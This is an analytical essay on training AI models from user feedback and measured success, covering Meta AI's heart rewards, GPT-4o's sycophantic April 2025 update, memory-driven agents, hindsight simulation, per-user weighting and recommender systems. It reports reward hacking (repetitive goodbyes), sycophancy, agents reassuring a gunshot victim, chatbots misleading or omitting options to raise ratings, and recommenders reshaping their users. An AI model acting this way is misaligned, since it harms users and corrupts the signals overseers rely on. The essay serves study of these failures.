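The 28 per cent gain is an increase from 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand replies. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to about 19 per cent. Safety scores fell too, by similar amounts in both versions. The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent fall in helpfulness.

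The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking in a real product. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. After training, the heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye after every message, even when the user's message was gibberish. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the milder version, but that version still nearly tripled its use of "bye", and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward for hearts pushed Meta AI towards ending conversations, whereas BlenderBot's reward for replies had pushed it towards provoking people to continue.

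The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved these problems. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, so that a charming goodbye could not make up for an unhelpful answer.

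### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o to all users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second account, from 2 May, said the update combined several changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say how much weight each reward had, but Meta's experiment shows how this can happen. Adding a reward gives the existing ones a smaller share of the training, even if nobody changes them.

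Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, measuring thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People seemed to like the new model. As in Cursor's test of Composer, this was weak evidence, because training had rewarded the model for doing well on similar measures. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

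By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over qualitative doubts, even when A/B tests look good.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A version known internally as HH did best of the candidates for the update in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

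OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a more precise warning than its account suggests.

OpenAI described GG, the version restored in the rollback, as more balanced, but GG had also been sycophantic, and the company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so these cases are evidence about the dangers of ChatGPT's behaviour more broadly and cannot show what the thumbs reward caused. In June 2026, 42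 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The episode gives mixed support to Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacks. Vocal users exposed this one within days, but the users in the A/B test had rewarded it.

### Agents that remember their ratings

The problem persists even with frozen weights if a model can read its own past scores. Shao and colleagues gave agents a memory of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. They tested seven models on 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had scored well at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memory, no model did so. In one medical case, the agent reassured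 a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows how readily models follow a misleading record but doesn't measure how often such records arise. They also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds, testing it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, one customer had given it a high rating after it granted an unreasonable refund. The agent inferred that refunds earn good ratings, and this changed how it treated other customers.

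Telling the agents to treat memories as references and to decide independently reduced the unsafe rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent, but they still made unsafe choices about half the time.

### Scoring after the consequences are known

Liang and colleagues address delayed harm by simulating the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They do this because waiting to ask users later is slow, and it is unethical to let a chatbot mislead people just to see how they feel afterwards.

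In the shopping experiments, the chatbot knows the price and eight features of three products. A simulated customer with one essential requirement talks to the chatbot, then buys a product or leaves. The simulation next reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. A simulated judge compares the service with a second shop's only after this step, and these comparisons are used to train the chatbot. A large Llama model plays the customer and the judge and simulates the outcome.

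The mathematical point is about whose beliefs determine the score. A customer who rates the chat immediately is estimating

E[U(s)], with s drawn from b

where U is how well things turn out, s is the true state of the world (such as whether the television has 8K), and b is what the customer now believes about it. The chatbot can raise this estimate by changing b, without improving anything. With hindsight, the score becomes

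E[U(s)], with s drawn from W

where W is a world model, a simulator that predicts the outcome without reading the chatbot's claims. Persuading the customer that a television has 8K no longer makes the simulated television have it.

The researchers measured the real benefit by scoring no purchase as 0 and a purchase that failed the requirement as −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scored 0.77. Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the real benefit fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings produced satisfaction of only 0.41, but a benefit of 0.18. With immediate ratings, the benefit fell less (to −0.51) when the model learned from a fixed set of comparisons than when it kept generating new answers during training, which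 is closer to how a deployed model learns.

The researchers then tested another pair of models on 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
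| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Training on immediate feedback also did damage outside shopping. On a standard test of whether a model can recognise invented answers, accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent after training on immediate feedback, but was 58 per cent after training with hindsight.

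### Why simulated hindsight is weaker than real outcomes

The shop is unusually easy to simulate because a table lists the features of every television. No such table lists what will happen to a tenant who sends a particular letter. The participants in the human study also bought nothing real, and they read answers the researchers had generated in advance.

Simulated outcomes can be wrong in a consistent way. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, since they do not depend on what it tells the user, but it can still learn to benefit from them. If a simulator overrates expensive courses, a chatbot that steers students towards those courses will earn more reward, and the students will pay more for courses that are worse than the simulator predicted. The results do suggest that the method tolerates some error, since the real benefit was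 still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model served as its own simulator.

Hindsight also covers only what the simulation reveals. In one published failure, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 machine and a $770 machine both have them. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the $950 machine and says that no other qualifies. The customer buys it, learns that the racks are adjustable and has no reason to complain, because the simulation never reveals the cheaper machine. The method had reduced lies about the product people bought, but it did not penalise the chatbot for leaving out the others.

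Real outcomes share part of this weakness, since people do not always find out that they have been misled. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when a user's actions or value judgments had actually become distorted, which suggests that some people came to regret what had happened. It stayed above average when the user's beliefs about reality had become distorted. Waiting longer before recording success would help more with distorted actions and value judgments than with distorted beliefs, because users may still believe what the model told them.

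### What waiting costs

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a developer can miss by scoring too early. If each future step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, then stopping after N steps leaves out at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ at 0.99 per day, a score taken after a month could miss 73 per cent of that difference, and one taken after a year about 2.5 per cent. Waiting longer therefore makes the score more accurate, but nearly every other consideration in training is a reason to score early.

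Long waits make the data out of date. Cursor replaces its Tab model about every two hours, so a reaction that arrived after 30 days would apply to a model roughly 360 versions old. Long waits also shrink the data, because people change products, lose interest or do not answer when a company asks how things went. Those who do answer may not be typical.

It is also harder to tell which answers contributed to a final outcome. A tenant may consult an assistant 40 times before winning back a deposit. If the developer rewards all 40 answers, training reinforces the wrong ones along with the right ones. Suppose a better kind of answer raises the immediate acceptance rate by four percentage points but the final success rate by only one, because so much else affects the result. The number of records needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer would need about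 16 times as many records to detect the effect on final success. If only one user in ten reports the outcome, the developer would need about 160 times as many conversations.

In one Meta study, Pang and colleagues tried to score each BlenderBot message by how much the user wrote in the rest of the conversation, or by how many more times the user replied, but could not train a useful classifier on either measure. The next reply was much easier to predict. In another Meta study, Han and colleagues similarly warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

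Even a short delay in measuring success leaves doubt about what the result means. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (May 2026), an Intercom customer asked the company to report how many people open a new conversation within a chosen time after Fin has supposedly solved their problem. A two-month window would catch a fix that fails in the second week, which a two-day window would miss, but it would also count many people who came back about something else.

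## Whose success is counted, and how much

Even a developer who could record every success correctly would have to decide how much each person's success counts. In the pooled objective, the factor w_u does this for user u. A developer who never thinks about these factors still sets them, because averaging over all the records makes each user count in proportion to the records they supply:

w_u = n_u q_u / Σ_v n_v q_v

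Here n_u is the number of requests user u makes, q_u is the fraction of those requests that become training records, and the sum runs over all users v. If q_u is the same for everyone, a user who makes 500 requests a day counts 500 times as much as a user who makes one. A user whose contract forbids training has a q_u of zero and does not count.

### How frequency of use can change the winner

Suppose 100 people use an assistant that can either give terse, technical answers (style A) or explain each step (style B). Seventy of them do slightly better with A, and the other thirty do much better with B.

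| | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Seventy users | 60% | 50% |
| Thirty users | 10% | 80% |
| Average if each person counts equally | 45% | 59% |
| Average if the seventy send ten requests each and the thirty send one | 58% | 51% |

B has the higher average if each person counts equally. If the developer averages over requests instead, A has the higher average even though nobody's needs have changed, because the seventy people supply 700 of the 730 records. A overtakes B once each of the seventy makes more than three times as many requests as each of the thirty.

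Either way of counting is defensible. Over those 730 requests, with the switch from B to A, the seventy gain 70 successes and the thirty lose 21, so the assistant does more useful work in total. The seventy may also depend on it all day, while the thirty open it once a week. But the switch leaves the thirty with three successes between them, and some may use the assistant rarely because it has never worked well for them. The right count depends on whether the developer wants to serve requests or people, which cannot be determined from the success records.

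The conflict disappears if the model can tell the two groups apart, because it can then use A for the seventy and B for the thirty. The average over people rises to 66 per cent, and how much each group counts no longer matters. A cue that identifies each person's group correctly nine times in ten still gives much of this benefit, with an average of 63 per cent. But the model has to learn the cue from the data, and only about 4 per cent of the records come from the smaller group.

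### People who leave and successes that go unseen

Users who quit stop supplying records. The thirty would have good reason to quit an assistant that used style A, since it would fail them nine times in ten. If more than twenty of them did, A would have the higher average even with each remaining person counted equally. A developer who released A by mistake could therefore find that later data seemed to justify it. This argument rests on arithmetic, but researchers can check it against recommender systems, which have served people with minority tastes for years.

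Some people count less because their successes are hard to detect. Suppose the software detects every success among the seventy but misses more than two thirds of the successes among the thirty and records them as failures. A again comes out ahead, even if everyone makes the same number of requests. Such gaps are likely when people use one assistant for different kinds of work, because a kept edit is easier to record than a returned deposit. People who never use emoji had the same disadvantage in Meta's experiment with hearts.

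### Who the data terms leave out

*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. ChatGPT does so unless the user opts out by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting or filing a request. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that opting out does not affect data OpenAI has already used, and that some users say the setting came back on after an app update or a change of subscription plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

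Anthropic may train on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it or joins a scheme such as its trusted tester programme. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve how it detects violations and enforces its rules. Even when a user allows training, Anthropic leaves out incognito chats and the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. A training record may therefore contain a user's thanks for a summary but not the document the model summarised.

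Business customers are often left out of the pool by default. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (which other companies use to build on its models) unless the organisation opts in. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on customers' data when Privacy Mode is on, and Cursor's *Privacy and data* says the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. When the mode is off, Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions, according to wording that the terms archive ConductAtlas captured on 9 September 2026, before the product became Grok Build.

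Because of these defaults, Cursor's pool probably overrepresents people who work alone. Programmers at a large company may work on old, sprawling code unlike a hobbyist's project, and their acceptances and rejections mostly do not count unless the company has chosen to share them.

Someone who opts out of training to protect their privacy also gives up influence over the model. If lawyers, doctors and people with sensitive problems opt out more often than others, their needs count for less. The companies' terms show who can opt out, but not how many people do or how they differ from those who stay in.

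### What OpenAI and Meta disclose about Dots and Muse

Personal agents carry out long tasks in a user's accounts, so they could supply much richer evidence of success than a chat window. When OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026, it offered them only to paying subscribers on its Pro plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sabrina Ortiz that the limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use the feature (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). By 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* listed the agents as available on Plus, Pro and business plans.

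The same announcement describes Dots as learning what matters to each user, and OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, describes them as learning continuously from feedback. An agent can learn one person's preferences by storing notes, so neither description shows that OpenAI trains the shared weights on what Dots learn. If OpenAI applies ChatGPT's general terms to Dots, the training pool includes the agents of Plus and Pro subscribers by default, but not those of business customers.

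Meta's Muse has a free version. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use people's queries by default, but users can turn this off. PolitiFact found no such option for Meta's older chatbot in November 2025. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also says that users can opt out of training, and that Muse does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. Meta also plans a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. Meta could not score tasks in that version by reading them, so its count of successes might leave out the most privacy-minded users.

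Paid tiers also affect how often people appear in the data. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for "real power users". On 29 October, OpenAI (2026) doubled the allowance for Codex, its coding agent, and for its Work feature on two of its Pro plans. A subscriber who uses twice as much can supply twice as many records. This can happen even if neither company deliberately gives paying customers extra weight, and a developer could prevent it by limiting how much each account contributes.

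### Pooling preferences instead of successes

Developers often record which of two answers a person prefers instead of scoring each answer separately. Pooling these preferences also changes how much weight each person's preferences get, even if everyone supplies the same number of comparisons.

In the example above, suppose each of the 100 users compares one answer in each style and chooses the style that works better for them. A wins by 70 votes to 30, although B produces more successes per person. The votes show which style each user prefers, but not that the preference is worth ten percentage points to some users and seventy to others.

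Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem in general. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the input of the model that learns from it, such as who gave the feedback. The standard method assigns each answer a single score that best explains all the comparisons. The researchers prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, this ranks answers by their *Borda count*:

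BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b p(a, b)

where m is the number of possible answers and p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers a to b. An answer compared with itself counts as one half. In the example, A's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. In effect, the method averages an answer's position in each person's ranking and ignores how far apart the answers are.

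Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of answers teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

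The paper proves that comparisons rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but that no method can guarantee the right ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage, since the researchers note that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

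Researchers also tested what happens when a single scoring model learns from people applying different standards. They trained scoring models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. They then tried the models on jailbreak prompts, which aim to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Ratings used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
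|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Scoring models trained on the pooled ratings kept most of the ability to judge helpfulness but lost much of the protection against harmful answers. The experiment used real ratings but did not train a chatbot on the models' scores, so it did not measure how such a chatbot would behave.

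### How much benefit comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called *distortion*. This is the highest average benefit that a model could give its users, divided by the average benefit that the trained model gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get on average half the benefit that was achievable.

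The paper assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to a user. The probability that the user prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u(x) is what x is worth to that user and β sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. With β at 5, a user facing the largest possible difference makes the better choice 99.3 per cent of the time. A user with half as much at stake still does so 92.4 per cent of the time. The first user has twice as much to lose but hardly any more voting power.

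In the worst case that Gölz and colleagues construct, a small minority gets the full benefit from one answer and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from every answer except that one. They choose the group sizes so that every answer wins half of its comparisons. The minority's answer gives the higher average benefit, but the pooled votes don't show this, and collecting more of them does not help.

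With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Even the best method may therefore deliver only about 40 per cent of the achievable benefit. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit by training a model to hold its own in comparisons against every alternative the developer permits. Standard training on comparisons has a worse guarantee. When a penalty also keeps the model close to an earlier version, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

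The exponential case relies on comparing answers whose mix is very different from what the earlier model tends to give. Online training usually collects reactions to the current model's own answers, and the paper leaves open how bad the distortion can become when the two mixes match. These results are all theoretical worst cases, so they do not estimate the loss in any product.

### What changes when the data are success scores

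Recording success avoids the central problem with comparisons, because a large difference stays large after pooling. If a user succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the recorded ones and zeros average 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on benefit scores recovers the average benefit when there is hidden context. Similarly, Gölz and colleagues recall that if people vote for an answer with probability equal to its value to them, the vote total is an unbiased estimate of its total value.

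The Borda result and the limits on distortion therefore do not apply to a developer who averages success scores directly. They can apply if the developer trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiments.

Hidden context, however, causes problems with either kind of data. A model that cannot tell the seventy from the thirty has to give both groups the same style. The developer can measure this compromise accurately by averaging success scores, but the thirty can still lose out if the seventy supply most of the records.

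People can also gain by misreporting either kind of data. Under a Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. A user rating answers can do something similar by giving a thumbs-down to everything but a favourite. Faking success is harder when it is measured by whether a programmer keeps an edit, because the programmer then has to work with that code.

Success scores also usually omit how much a success matters. Suppose 80 per cent of the college applicants have high incomes and the rest have low incomes. An answer that mentions the Pell Grant satisfies 70 per cent of the high-income applicants and 90 per cent of the low-income ones. An answer that leaves it out satisfies 85 per cent of the high-income applicants and 50 per cent of the low-income ones. The average success rate is 74 per cent with the grant and 78 per cent without it, so training removes it.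 The score counts a student who can now afford college the same as one who was spared an irrelevant paragraph.

### When the operator defines success

In customer service, the business that deploys the model (the *operator*) often decides what counts as success, though its customers are the ones who need help. Operator and customer usually agree on what success is when the customer wants to reset a password, but they may disagree when the customer wants a refund, since the operator may be content if the customer stops asking.

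Intercom's Fin, which resolves about 2 million queries a week, is a documented case of a model trained on resolutions. VentureBeat reports that Intercom took an open model, trained it further on years of customer-service data, and built reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes". That description leaves open whether the training counted soft resolutions, in which the customer simply leaves, or only confirmed ones.

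The businesses that use Fin, rather than the people who write to them, decide whether conversations enter the pool. According to Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, Intercom trains on real conversations after removing identifying details, and these businesses can opt out. Intercom automatically excludes companies whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia and those with a business associate agreement, a contract that US health privacy law requires for handling patients' data. If Intercom averages over conversations, a large retailer will count far more than a small clinic, even if both allow training.

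The published results suggest that training made Fin better at its job. Intercom reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 per cent when Intercom introduced its own model, Apex 1.0. That rise could reflect better answers or more customers giving up. Intercom also reports 65 per cent fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which supports the first explanation. It reports 8.6 per cent more "confirmed resolutions" with the next version, Apex 2.0. If these require the customer's confirmation, they exclude customers who gave up without replying.

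Intercom's Fergal Reid told Anthropic that the company never wanted "a deflection engine that would just frustrate a customer", and that truly resolving questions is the better approach in the long run. This argument is convincing where frustrated customers can go elsewhere, because bad service eventually loses the operator business. It is less convincing for a water company or a benefits office, whose customers have no alternative. Even a business with competitors may prefer that a customer abandon an expensive refund claim.

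In an interview on Chain of Thought, a podcast about AI engineering, Reid discussed why Fin gets more resolutions when it responds more slowly. This finding is hard to interpret without knowing how Intercom counts success. A model that takes longer may produce a better answer, but a customer who tires of waiting and leaves may also be counted as a soft resolution. Asking customers whether their problem was solved would help separate the two explanations, but only for those who reply.

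### What smaller groups gain from the pool

People with unusual needs may still do better in a pool that gives them little weight than they would alone. A success rate measured on the thirty users' 30 requests is typically off by about nine percentage points, while one measured on all 730 requests is off by less than two. If everyone needs the assistant to read files correctly or write code that runs, the seventy users' requests provide evidence that the thirty could not gather by themselves.

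Intercom's experience supports this. The gaming company gained from a model trained on many businesses' conversations, but it was one of Intercom's largest customers, so its gain is little evidence about small ones. Fin's engineers also trained a model on data from across the platform for the part of the system that searches a company's help articles. The result surprised them, because they had doubted that a model trained on a small, specialised dataset could compete with open models trained on billions of examples. Pooling also helped the three simulated users in the OpenClaw-RL experiment, who each had a different kind of task.

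Pooling is most useful for skills that everyone needs, but it does the most harm when users want different answers to requests that look alike. Giving each user a separate model would remove this conflict, but no model could then learn from other users' results.

Groups outside the pool can also benefit if they use the same model. If a clinic's contract keeps its conversations out of Fin's training, its assistant may still have learned from retailers how to handle a change of address, but it will not have learned from the clinic's own patients which prescription questions it keeps getting wrong.

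## What recommender systems show

Many of these problems appeared in social networks, video sites and online shops long before they appeared in chatbots. A *recommender system* picks the posts, videos or products each person sees, and companies have trained such systems on pooled behaviour for about two decades. Researchers have therefore run field experiments on thousands of people, and internal documents show what happened when one company changed its success signal.

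The training loop resembles the one behind Cursor's Tab, except that a recommender ranks existing items by how it predicts a user will react, and the company retrains it on everyone's clicks, views and shares. One common method, *matrix factorisation*, gives each user u a list of numbers θ_u and each item i a list β_i. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score:

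s = θ_u · β_i

The list θ_u is personal, but everyone's behaviour helps to determine β_i, so one person's viewing affects what other people see.

### What people engage with and what they want

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted.

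In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the newest tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, the comparison isolates most of what the algorithm added to those choices.

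The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied among themselves.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
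| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. Yet users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But most of the hostility it removed had targeted the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Tweets from political opponents also became rarer. People's considered wishes can therefore be one-sided too, which is one reason some designers prefer to rank posts by whether opposing groups both approve of them.

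Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the algorithm had chosen about half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The main results still held when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content.

### How longer sessions can make people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose behaviour conflicts with their own preferences. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

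In the model, a user looks at a series of posts. The reflective part of the user's mind wants to see some number of them and then stop. The impulsive part reacts faster, and when a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Four numbers describe the visit:

- v is the average value of a post while the user still wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
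- q is the chance, after each post, that the user still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post triggers the impulsive part.

The user wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and then sees another p/(1 − p) out of impulse. Each unwanted post has no value and costs W in lost time, so the average net benefit of a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten posts per visit and each is worth 0.5 more than the alternative. The company then makes its posts steadily harder to resist.

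| Chance that a post triggers impulse | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 85% | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

At 85 per cent a visit would be worth −0.7, so the user's reflective part would foresee this and the user would stay away. Engagement rises at every step until the user leaves. The company could also have lengthened visits to 14 posts by offering material that people want more of. If p stays at 50 per cent and the user wants 13 posts instead of ten, the visit lasts 14 posts but is worth 5.5. An A/B test that measured only the length of visits could not distinguish the two changes.

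Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company cares only about its users' welfare, so the damage comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. They propose collecting other evidence about which kinds of content people regret, because cutting everything tempting would also remove things people are glad to have seen. The model is a simplification and assumes that the reflective part's wishes are the real ones, but it explains how someone can be among a site's heaviest users shortly before deleting their account.

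### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook changed its News Feed in January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a business motive as well in internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

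The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five. A significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, four significant comments from people arguing under a post earned it 120 points, while 100 likes earned it 100.

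That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled to spread. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Political parties had noticed the same thing. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

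The company's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. One memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, so the idea behind the change was partly right. The problem was that comments earned points whether they were condolences or insults.

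Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a bonus for posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the bonus for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the faulty measure it was meant to correct.

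These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, but they are not a controlled experiment. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic, and politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Still, the parties' reports show that publishers and politicians learned what the formula rewarded and produced more of it, which changed the feed for everyone, an effect that a test on individual users would miss.

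### Raising the score by changing the users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by affecting its users so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news site might drive away readers whose tastes are hard to predict, or strengthen the interests of those who stay.

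A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its score, but training does not always teach it to do so. If each update depends only on the current click, training does not reward the recommender for making tomorrow's clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*, and they built small tests to find out when it stops being hidden.

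In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for better conditions later. The researchers set the program to count only the current reward, so it should defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

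They then added *population-based training*, in which many copies learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, cooperation became common, although each program still learned only from its immediate reward. Q-learning, a different method, sometimes failed even without this selection, continuing to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

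Another experiment simulated a news site. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Selecting among 20 recommenders improved accuracy sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, those trained with selection had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

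The simulation guaranteed that readers would change, so it is not evidence of how much real readers change. It does show that selection can increase the change. One possible remedy is to rotate the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

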